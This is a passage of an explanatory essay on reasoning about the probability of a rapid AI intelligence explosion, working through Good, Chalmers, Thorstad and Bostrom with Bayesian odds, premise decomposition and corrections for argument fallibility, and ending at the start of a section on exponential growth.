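# How to justify a small credence in a rapid intelligence explosion from intuition and analogy

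## What is being claimed, and what a small credence in it means

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of advances arrive within months or less. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and it remained a thought experiment for most of the time since. It is now a practical question because AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and those companies aim to automate the rest of the research. The evidence on whether an explosion will follow is still largely indirect, and many people who weigh it end up with a feeling such as "probably not, but it might come early". Arguing for or against that feeling requires knowing which event it concerns and how strong it is.

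### Good's argument and the feedback loop

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

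The word "unquestionably" is stronger than Good's premises justify. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the repetition is only implicit: the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. The premises support the first improvement, but they don't establish how large the later ones are or how long each one takes. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gains keep halving. Every machine then designs a better successor, but none is ever more than about 22% better than the first, so there is no explosion.

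Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, restate the loop for the present AI industry. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that fits years of advances into months or less. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems, and the cycle repeats. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but the paper estimates that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, the chips of a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

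Chan and colleagues concentrate on a software-driven explosion, in which all the progress comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Improved software can be used for further research immediately, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first. Several frictions slow this feedback loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues conclude that the loop could overcome these frictions, but they describe their evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

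Other writers use the term for different events. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) is about decades of general scientific and technological progress happening in years or months, which requires laboratories and factories to keep up, as well as AI research. The definition by Chan and colleagues suits forecasters better because it specifies the pace of progress but not the shape of the curve. Ord gives the example of a tenfold speed-up that leaves the shape of progress unchanged. It would deliver a decade of progress every year, so it would count as an explosion on this definition even without runaway growth.

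### Four claims that people run together

"I believe in an intelligence explosion" can mean any of these:

- **Possibility.** AI-driven research could, under some achievable conditions, produce an explosion.
- **Conditional claim.** If AI systems take over all of AI research, an explosion will follow.
- **Date.** An explosion will happen before some stated year.
- **Speed.** The explosion will fit at least a stated amount of progress into a stated time. Any explosion is fast by definition, but three years of progress in one year and ten years in four months are very different events.

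Someone can consistently assign 90% to an intelligence explosion being possible, 50% to the conditional claim and 5% to an explosion before 2030. The claim about 2030 can't be more probable than the claim about possibility, because anything that happens by 2030 must also be possible. Adding requirements about speed can only lower the probability.

These differences are easily lost in conversation. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees used "takeoff", "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" more or less interchangeably, and all but two were comfortable talking about an explosion as the natural result of automating AI research. They differed widely on when it would come and how fast it would be. Their agreement is also weaker evidence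 than it looks, because the team had invited 182 people and recruited many of them through their published work on closely related topics.

Good's failed prediction shows why the date needs separate treatment. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. This is evidence against Good's sense of timing but not against the conditional argument. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on the timing of explosions, describes an odder case. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without the population becoming infinite.

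Sceptics, too, differ in which claim they reject. The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that on present data this loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He is disputing the conditional claim, not the claim that an explosion is possible. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) argues that the best sceptical arguments show at most that believers are wrong about speed and scale, not about the direction in which AI is heading.

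### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Their prior is the credence they hold before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Working with evidence is easier if the probability is restated as odds, the ratio of the chance that the claim is true to the chance that it is false. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 20% is 1 to 4.

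Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule in odds form states that the new odds equal the old odds times this ratio. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Suppose you wonder whether your neighbours are on holiday. At this time of year you would give it a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Then you see that their car is gone. It would be gone nine times in ten if they were on holiday and about three times in ten if they were not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 9, and your credence rises to 25%. In the evening a light comes on in their kitchen. They could have set a timer, but you judge the light four times as likely if they are at home as if they are away. You therefore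 multiply the odds by one quarter, which gives 1 to 12, or about 8%.

Multiplying ratios like this is valid only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. A second neighbour who mentions the missing car has told you nothing new. Similarly, if five arguments for an intelligence explosion all rest on one trend line, treating them as independent counts that trend line five times.

The rule also shows how much evidence can raise a small credence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a credence of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, to about 3%. Moving from 1% to even odds takes a ratio of 99, while moving from 10% takes a ratio of 9. No evidence can raise a credence of exactly zero. Good, a Bayesian who didn't believe in God, assigned a small positive probability to God's existence for this reason, as Gizmodo recounts.

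### How small is small, and when does it matter?

A "small but non-negligible" credence can be taken to mean roughly 1% to 20%, though both limits are conventions. Calling a credence above 20% "small" starts to be misleading. The lower limit is 1% because intuition and analogy are too imprecise for distinguishing 0.5% from 0.05%, though a careful model sometimes makes that possible.

Whether a credence is negligible depends on the decisions it could affect. On a simple expected-value calculation, a precaution that costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ if an event occurred is worth buying when the event's probability exceeds $C/L$. If a ministry can spend 2 million on contingency plans that would save 100 million in an intelligence explosion, the threshold is 2%. An official whose credence is 1% should decline, while officials at 5% and 15% should both approve the spending and need not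 settle their disagreement first. If the plans would save only half as much, the threshold doubles to 4%. A credence is therefore non-negligible if replacing it with zero would change at least one decision that its holder or the people they advise actually face.

The test can be applied to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted between Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil gave a large software-driven intelligence explosion in the next three years a probability of 10–20%, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Both thought the world needs a serious plan either way, so the gap between their estimates hardly matters for that decision. It may matter more for whether to pause development, which Erdil considers premature, although the two also disagree about how well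 future AI systems would treat people. In the wider debate, credences now range from a few per cent, which someone persuaded by Naam's arithmetic might hold, to above 50%.

### From a feeling to a statement that can be resolved

"I have a feeling it might come early" cannot turn out wrong, so it cannot turn out right either. To repair it, one has to supply an event, a threshold, a date and the conditions under which the forecast applies. One version reads:

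> Before 1 January 2030, there will be a period of twelve months or less in which frontier AI advances by at least three years' worth of progress at the average pace of 2020–2024, with AI systems doing most of the research behind the advance. The forecast is void if governments or the leading companies halt automated AI research for six months or more before AI progress reaches that threshold.

The statement uses a fixed baseline because a threshold defined by "the current pace" would rise each time progress sped up. For example, Williams cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate.

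Forecasters must also agree beforehand on how to measure "progress" and who will judge it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same improvement is exponential, so three years' worth of progress means different things on the two scales. Chan and colleagues concede in an endnote that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky" and leave it to future work, so any wording will be somewhat imprecise.

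Rough figures can show how much each part of the claim affects the credence. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates the speed of progress given full automation. It assumes that each human researcher is replaced by 30 equally able AI systems thinking at 30 times human speed, that computing power stays constant, and that work never pauses for human review. In simulations that vary the uncertain quantities, three or more years of progress fit into one year about 60% of the time, and ten or more years about 20% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 30% chance to full automation arriving early enough for the statement above, and a 60% chance to its arriving in time for a 2035 deadline.

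| Wording | Full automation in time | Threshold met, given automation | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above: 3 years of progress in 12 months, before 2030 | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| 10 years in 12 months | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 years in 12 months, before 2035 | 60% | 60% | 36% |

One person with one set of beliefs can therefore report anything from 3% to 36%. The forecast's conditions also affect the number. If the same person gives a 25% chance of a halt, and a halt counts as a "no" instead of voiding the forecast, the 18% in the first row drops to about 14%. The table is only a rough guide to the size of these differences, because the products leave out explosions that begin before automation is complete and Forethought's researchers have little confidence in their exact figures.

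Published probabilities need to be read the same way. A thinly traded market on the prediction site Manifold, *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?*, stood at 66%. To resolve yes, it requires a hundredfold gain in software efficiency over five years, with AI doing most of the research by the end. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software already doubles the efficiency of training every four and a half months, which would yield a gain of about ten thousandfold in five years with no acceleration at all. The automation of research is therefore the harder condition to meet. The 66% doesn't conflict with Erdil's 10–20%, because Erdil had in mind something like ten years of progress in six months. Anyone who shares Erdil's view should give the milder statement above at least as much credence.

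### Why nobody can test it directly

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on hundreds of days can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. No such check is possible for an intelligence explosion, which would happen at most once. Suppose one person gives the statement above a probability of 5%, another gives it 15%, and no explosion has happened by 2030. The first person gave that outcome a probability of 95% and the second 85%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 in favour of the first. After more than three years of waiting, an onlooker would have almost no reason to prefer one forecast over the other.

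An explosion would distinguish them better, favouring the second by a ratio of 3, but that evidence would come too late to help. People want the credence to decide what to prepare, and Chan and colleagues warn that the chance to act may be gone once an explosion begins. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up.

Watching for the early stages is more promising but also limited, because the beginning of an accelerating curve can look much like steady exponential growth. One question in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* is how soon an observer could tell them apart. Ord adds a mathematical obstacle for the most extreme case, growth that heads towards a vertical line on the graph. Whether growth is of that kind depends on its entire course, so measurements over a limited stretch can neither establish it nor rule it out without strong assumptions about the rest. The tenfold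 speed-up in Chan and colleagues' milder definition would be easier to detect, since it would show in the pace itself, but only once it was under way. Ord still treats measurements of the feedback loop as limited evidence, which in Bayes' rule means a likelihood ratio not very far from 1.

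## Turning a hunch into an explicit argument

Most people begin with a hunch because there is so little to measure directly. After using the latest models and reading about the feedback loop, they feel that an explosion might arrive early. Whether that feeling should raise anyone's credence depends on where it came from.

### When a hunch is evidence

Some hunches deserve a lot of trust. Nurses in neonatal intensive care have recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, without at first being able to explain how. Experienced fire commanders notice when a house is likely to collapse. In other professions, equally confident people perform poorly. Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to find out what makes the difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

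Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuition works. They agreed that reliable intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate, and that it can be accurate only if the task is predictable.

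Forecasts of an intelligence explosion meet neither condition. Since none has happened, nobody knows which cues precede one, and no forecaster has learned from wrongly predicting one. Long-range forecasting goes badly even where there are many past cases to study. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts, in which highly educated experts made no better long-term predictions than untrained newspaper readers. Their conclusion that the task is "simply impossible" goes further than this evidence, which shows that expertise didn't help but doesn't rule out other methods.

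Working in AI improves a person's intuition about an intelligence explosion less than one might expect. Kahneman and Klein describe professional skill as "fractionated". An auditor, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at spotting fraud. An engineer who has launched hundreds of training runs may have a reliable sense of which ones will fail, but that sense comes from quick, repeated feedback about training runs, not about what happens once AI takes over all research.

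A strong feeling is no better than a weak one. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how coherent a person's information is, whatever its quality. People also tend to replace a hard question with an easier one. When told that a student called Julie read fluently at age four, most people immediately think of a university grade as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. Someone estimating the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030 may likewise be reporting how much the last AI model they used impressed them.

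A hunch that doesn't come from skill can still carry some information, and you can use Bayes' rule to weigh it. Suppose your credence in a rapid intelligence explosion is 2% before you count the hunch, or odds of 1 to 49. You judge that someone in your position would have this feeling 60% of the time if an explosion were coming and 20% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 49 and your credence rises to about 5.8%. But if you would have had the feeling either way, perhaps because you grew up on science fiction or because all your colleagues have it, the ratio is 1 and your credence stays at 2%.

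If having a hunch counts as evidence for an explosion, lacking one must count as evidence against it. On the same figures, the ratio for someone without the hunch is 40 to 80, or one half, which lowers 2% to about 1%. A ratio of 3 is too high for most people who have the hunch, because it comes from published news about AI and adds little once they have counted that news.

Identifying the cues behind a hunch may be more useful than guessing its likelihood ratio. Researchers identified the cues behind the nurses' hunches by interviewing them about particular infants, and some of those cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. People with a hunch about AI can similarly ask themselves which events prompted it and what would make it go away. The answers tend to be claims that other people can examine, such as "better AI researchers will build still better ones".

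### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took Good's version of that claim and spelled out what it requires. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step of the argument holds only if no "defeater" gets in the way:

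1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So superintelligence will arrive before too long.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Wars and deliberate bans are examples. Chalmers avoids defining the term as anything that would prevent superintelligence, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

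Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise requires an extendible method of building AI, meaning one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Programmers can improve a program or train a learning system for longer. Sexual reproduction is Chalmers's example of a method that isn't extendible, because doing it better won't necessarily produce more intelligent babies. The third premise, Good's loop, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

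The argument doesn't require a single thing called intelligence. Any capacity $G$ will do, such as programming ability, provided that it amplifies itself: a system with $\delta$ times as much of it as its maker can build a successor that is better again by at least the same factor. After $n$ generations,

$$G_n \ge \delta^n G_0$$

where $G_0$ is the human level and $\delta$ is greater than 1. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the hundredfold mark comes at generation 49. If each is 50% better, it comes at generation 12. The outcome matters to the rest of the world only if other abilities, such as doing science or designing weapons, rise along with $G$.

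This derivation leaves out how long a generation lasts. At three months each, roughly the time a large training run takes, 49 generations need about twelve years. Chalmers gets a faster result by adding a premise about speed. If AI systems design the hardware they run on and each doubling of speed halves the time to the next one, the steps take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls the rapid growth of computing resources a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion. Ord proves that a stepwise process can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. An explosion in the milder sense doesn't have to reach infinity, but it does need short generations. In a software-driven explosion the chips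 stay the same, so generations can get shorter only if the software becomes more efficient.

Chalmers's timescales are also loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A reader can therefore accept every premise and still think an explosion before 2030 very unlikely. Chalmers's credence in human-level AI before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half", but he would have been surprised if it had arrived within three decades of 2010.

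Chalmers recommends writing out the premises so that opponents can see which claims they must deny. They can argue that intelligence has an upper limit near the human level, that gains shrink from one generation to the next, that programming ability won't bring other abilities with it, or that people will choose to stop. Chalmers thinks a choice to stop is the most likely of these, and that shrinking gains may be the most serious obstacle within the growth process.

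### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad concentrates on those shrinking gains. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes only the claim that the intelligence of self-improving systems will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. A quantity that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

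Thorstad begins with the burden of proof, arguing that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In a footnote, Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability. This argument is therefore about the prior, and if the prior is low because of Thorstad's four other reasons, it would be a mistake to count the argument as further evidence.

Good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies and governments kept adding labour and capital to offset an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research. Automated researchers would face the same problem. Even a small decline in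 productivity with each cycle of self-improvement would become large over many cycles.

Bottlenecks could also slow an intelligence explosion. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects some components to be hard to improve quickly, since computer scientists have already worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, and new hardware requires mines, factories and power stations.

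Growth also faces physical and financial limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they draw too much energy, and a new chip factory costs billions. Engineers may find ways around these limits, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they look.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Researchers applied exponentially more computing power to chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, but performance improved at best linearly. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times as intelligent as those in 1972, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

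Chalmers defended proportionality by observing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that gains will stay proportionate over many generations. The argument also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

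Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) is more detailed. It divides the effort going into improving a system, weighted by quality, by the system's "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{\text{effort}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

If effort rises in proportion to intelligence $I$ and recalcitrance stays constant, then $dI/dt=cI$ for some constant $c$, which is ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming instead that recalcitrance falls as $1/I$. The equation becomes $dI/dt=cI^2$, and $I$ goes to infinity at time $1/(cI_0)$, where $I_0$ is the starting level.

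The argument then depends on whether improvement gets easier. Bostrom infers that it does from software advances and Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He reasons that if capacity doubles every eighteen months under constant effort, recalcitrance must be falling. Thorstad answers that transistors aren't intelligence and that the effort wasn't constant, as the eighteenfold fall in research productivity shows. After accounting for the growth in effort, the history suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

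Bostrom also suggests that simplified brain emulations, larger training sets and better hardware could bring rapid gains. Thorstad accepts that they could bring some, but sees no reason to expect the gains to last long enough to produce superintelligence. A single clever insight might be enough, or progress might leap once AI can reason generally about its own design, but Thorstad regards both possibilities as restatements of the hope for an explosion. The argument about recalcitrance is the most damaging part of this critique, because growth in Bostrom's model doesn't become explosive unless recalcitrance falls.

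### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find doesn't rule out accelerating progress. According to another footnote, declining research productivity means that a *fixed* amount of research achieves less over time. In the feedback loop, the amount of research grows because every improvement in AI adds to the research workforce. Progress slows if difficulty rises faster than the workforce and accelerates if the workforce grows faster. Settling which one happens takes measurement rather than philosophical argument.

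Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, take up this reply with a mathematical model and evidence about machine learning. They also separate strong and weak versions of the hypothesis, arguing that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments for it, and is much less vulnerable to the standard objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another response to the philosophical critics, similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly produce changes that matter for safety in a short time.

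In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad acknowledged that researchers had built models with different results, but called the weak hypothesis "an entirely different claim". On this account, defenders use the word "weak" to retreat from what they originally said. The accusation is partly fair, because Chalmers did mean a superintelligence to be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. But the distinction between weaker and stronger versions is older than the dispute. In 2010, Chalmers distinguished a loose, a moderate and a very strict sense of "singularity". *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time.

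The right credence depends on how well each objection applies to the statement being forecast, and hardly at all on who changed the claim under debate. Suppose the statement is that three years of progress will fit into twelve months before 2030. If a tenth of a process never speeds up, the whole process can still run up to ten times faster, and tripling its speed requires near-instant work on only two-thirds of it. Thorstad allows that harder ideas may be no severe threat to research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and three years of progress arguably falls within that range. The gains in chess are linear when measured in Elo rating, so their linearity depends on the choice of scale. Physical limits mostly restrict chips, which a software-driven explosion leaves unchanged, although the fixed stock of chips may itself become the bottleneck. Thorstad's case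 is therefore a good reason for a very low credence in thousandfold growth and a much weaker reason for a low credence in the milder statement.

A commenter raised a different worry in the online discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper. The paper's model treats additional copies of an AI researcher much like additional people, but the commenter objected that copies share the same blind spots, while science advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. A company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates, but copies of Ava stay as good as Ava, and each could retrain and develop new ideas. The commenter agreed that a few copies would raise output almost in proportion, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". If that is right, copies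 that the model counts as a million researchers would accomplish considerably less than a million human researchers.

### Putting numbers on the premises

Neither Chalmers nor Thorstad gives a probability for the whole claim. Some readers will think nobody should, since the inputs can only be educated guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds with the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the engineers who warned against the launch also had no large statistical trials to draw on. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to use qualitative judgements because they have nothing better.

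For the statement about 2030, four premises are enough:

1. AI systems take over most of AI research early enough for a twelve-month burst of progress to fit in before the deadline.
2. The extra research outruns the rising difficulty of new ideas, so progress keeps accelerating.
3. No bottleneck, such as scarce computing power or slow experiments, holds the pace below three times the 2020–2024 average until the deadline.
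4. Governments or companies do not deliberately halt the research first.

Each probability has to be conditional on the premises before it. Writing $A$, $F$, $B$ and $H$ for the four premises in order, the credence is

$$P(A)\times P(F\mid A)\times P(B\mid A,F)\times P(H\mid A,F,B)$$

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Premise | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
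| AI takes over most research in time | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Feedback outruns rising difficulty | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| No blocking bottleneck | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| No deliberate halt | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **All four** | **0.6%** | **5.6%** | **35%** |

A halt counts as a "no" here. If a halt instead voids the forecast, and is equally likely whatever else happens, the last premise is no longer needed and the middle figure becomes 8%.

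The optimist's result is about 59 times the pessimist's, although their estimates for any one premise differ by at most a factor of 3.5. Feedback and bottlenecks together account for a factor of about 12, so evidence on those two premises would do the most to narrow the gap. The two middle values of 0.4 multiply to 16%. Replacing them with Forethought's 60% estimate for three years' progress in one year raises the result from 5.6% to 21%.

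Someone unsure of the inputs shouldn't just report the middle column. If the three values in each row are equally likely and vary independently, the average result is 7%. If they rise and fall together, so that one of the three columns is entirely right, the average is almost 14%. They probably move together to some degree, because cheap, plentiful computing power would make both early automation and fewer bottlenecks more likely.

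### How a decomposition goes wrong

A coherent story feels more probable than its parts allow. Four steps that are each 80% likely make a persuasive story, yet all four happen only 41% of the time. Thorstad complained to Into AI Safety that the AI Futures Project took research that wasn't good enough to establish its views and packaged it as a story in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is a good defence against this kind of persuasion.

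But anyone who wants a small answer can get one by adding steps to the argument. Ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, and the person who chose 80% may have been reluctant to write 95%, which would have given 60%. An enthusiast could likewise list five conditions that must all hold for progress to remain ordinary, give each 80%, and conclude that ordinary progress has a 33% chance. Decomposing both the claim and its denial is a useful check, because if the two answers don't add up to 100%, at least one set of inputs is wrong.

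In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) describes a dispute over whether breaking a risk into steps biases the estimate. Joseph Carlsmith had broken the risk of an AI catastrophe into a chain of steps. Such chains tend to produce lower estimates, and Nate Soares argued that the method is biased. Sempere felt social pressure to accept that argument outright. But an estimate may also be low because the outcome really does require many things to happen, so Sempere proposes giving some probability to each explanation. That seems right for an intelligence explosion too, since one would be unlikely without automation or if development were halted.

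Treating the premises as independent is another error. A person asked about bottlenecks in isolation might give only a 25% chance that none will block progress. But if AI has already taken over most research and progress is accelerating, several possible bottlenecks must have turned out to be weak, so 40% may be more reasonable. Using 25% would cut the middle result from 5.6% to 3.5%. Dependence can also lower the result, since alarming progress makes governments more likely to order a halt.

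The list of premises may leave out a route to an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) surveys writers who say that readers of arguments for AI catastrophe mistake many possible paths for one long story. These writers recommend fault trees, diagrams that branch wherever an outcome can come about in more than one way. The four premises above omit one such path. Even if the feedback is eventually too weak to offset rising difficulty, the sudden arrival of a huge automated workforce could deliver three years of progress in one year before the pace falls back. Suppose this happens in 20% of the cases where AI takes over research in time but the feedback is too weak. This route adds $0.5\times0.6\times0.2\times0.7$, or 4.2%, which raises the total to 9.8%. The two probabilities can be added because the routes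 cannot both occur, since the first requires strong enough feedback and the second applies only when the feedback is too weak.

Sempere's main complaint is that people reason about arbitrarily capable AI and then apply their conclusions to the next few years. Sempere accepts that an arbitrarily powerful process would be dangerous and that continued progress would eventually produce very powerful ones, but it doesn't follow that the danger arrives with the first AI of above-human ability. It is easy to make the same mistake when assigning probabilities to the premises of Chalmers's argument. A probability of 90% may be reasonable for "AI will eventually do all of AI research", but the table should give the probability that this happens before 2030.

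Fuzzy concepts make distant forecasts worse. Sempere's example is the land value tax, which in theory distorts nothing because the supply of land is fixed. In practice, someone has to measure the land's value, and this may introduce inefficiency. "Most of AI research" is also fuzzy, because AI could write nearly all the code while people still choose every experiment. If a decomposition doesn't say whether that would count as most of AI research, people who agree about the facts will give different estimates.

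Sempere also worries that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing the case for AI risk, while people who found the idea absurd had dismissed it without writing a careful rebuttal. Finding more good arguments for AI risk than against it is then weak evidence that the risk is real. Sempere wrote this in January 2023, and critics such as Thorstad have since written some of the missing rebuttals.

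### When the argument itself may be wrong

A decomposition produces a probability only on the assumption that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), made this point about safety reports on particle colliders. If a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that the report contains a serious mistake is almost certainly larger, and that possibility dominates the real risk. For an event $X$ and an argument $S$,

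$$P(X)=P(X\mid S\text{ sound})\,P(S\text{ sound})+P(X\mid S\text{ unsound})\,P(S\text{ unsound})$$

A proof might put the chance of an explosion by 2030 at 0.1%. If you are 90% confident in the proof and would give the explosion a 10% chance if the proof failed, your credence should be $0.9\times0.1\%+0.1\times10\%$, or about 1.1%, eleven times the figure in the proof. Sempere suggests treating forecasting models the same way, by combining the model's probability with an estimate of the chance that the model is roughly right and a separate probability for the case where it isn't.

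Trust of 90% in a proof about an unprecedented event isn't too low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which restates the argument for courts, cites a finding that one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contains flawed statistical results. A flawed statistic often doesn't change the main conclusion, so this isn't the rate at which published conclusions are wrong. But those articles reported completed studies, and the proof would have to rely on shakier assumptions.

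More than nine-tenths of the 1.1% comes from the 10% credence that applies if the proof fails. If that fallback credence is 1% instead, the result is 0.19%, and if it is 30%, the result is 3.1%. So the calculation doesn't show that nobody's credence should fall below about 1%. It does show that an argument trusted at 90% can't push a credence below a tenth of its fallback value, but the argument from fallibility doesn't supply that value.

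Additional independent arguments also lower the floor. If there are two arguments for a probability of 0.1%, each with a 90% chance of being sound and failing for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If the credence would be 10% in that case, the overall credence is about 0.2%. Thorstad's reasons aren't independent in this way, because several of them rely on the same history of Moore's law and would tend to fail together.

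The same correction applies to people who think an explosion is likely. Suppose someone's argument implies a 95% chance of an explosion, they are 80% confident in the argument, and they would otherwise say 5%. They should report 77%. Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong moves the estimate towards the figure one would otherwise give, whether that figure is higher or lower.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg consider the objection that their reasoning proves too much, since it would also rule out dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove is perfectly safe. The formula suggests that dropping pencils is still fine, because even if a safety argument about pencils failed, the probability of disaster would be minuscule given how many have been dropped without one. Automated AI research has no such record. They also apply their reasoning to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance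 that safety reports should be taken at face value, the remaining 10% would matter. If a report gives a risk of one in a billion and the corrected figure is one in a million, the weighted risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

A related objection is Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action on a tiny probability by describing enormous stakes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this does not apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster people propose are far from tiny. The reply works only if those probabilities have independent support. Someone who defends a 1% credence in an explosion by citing fallibility still has to justify the 10% fallback, for instance by showing how often comparable changes have happened before.

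## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

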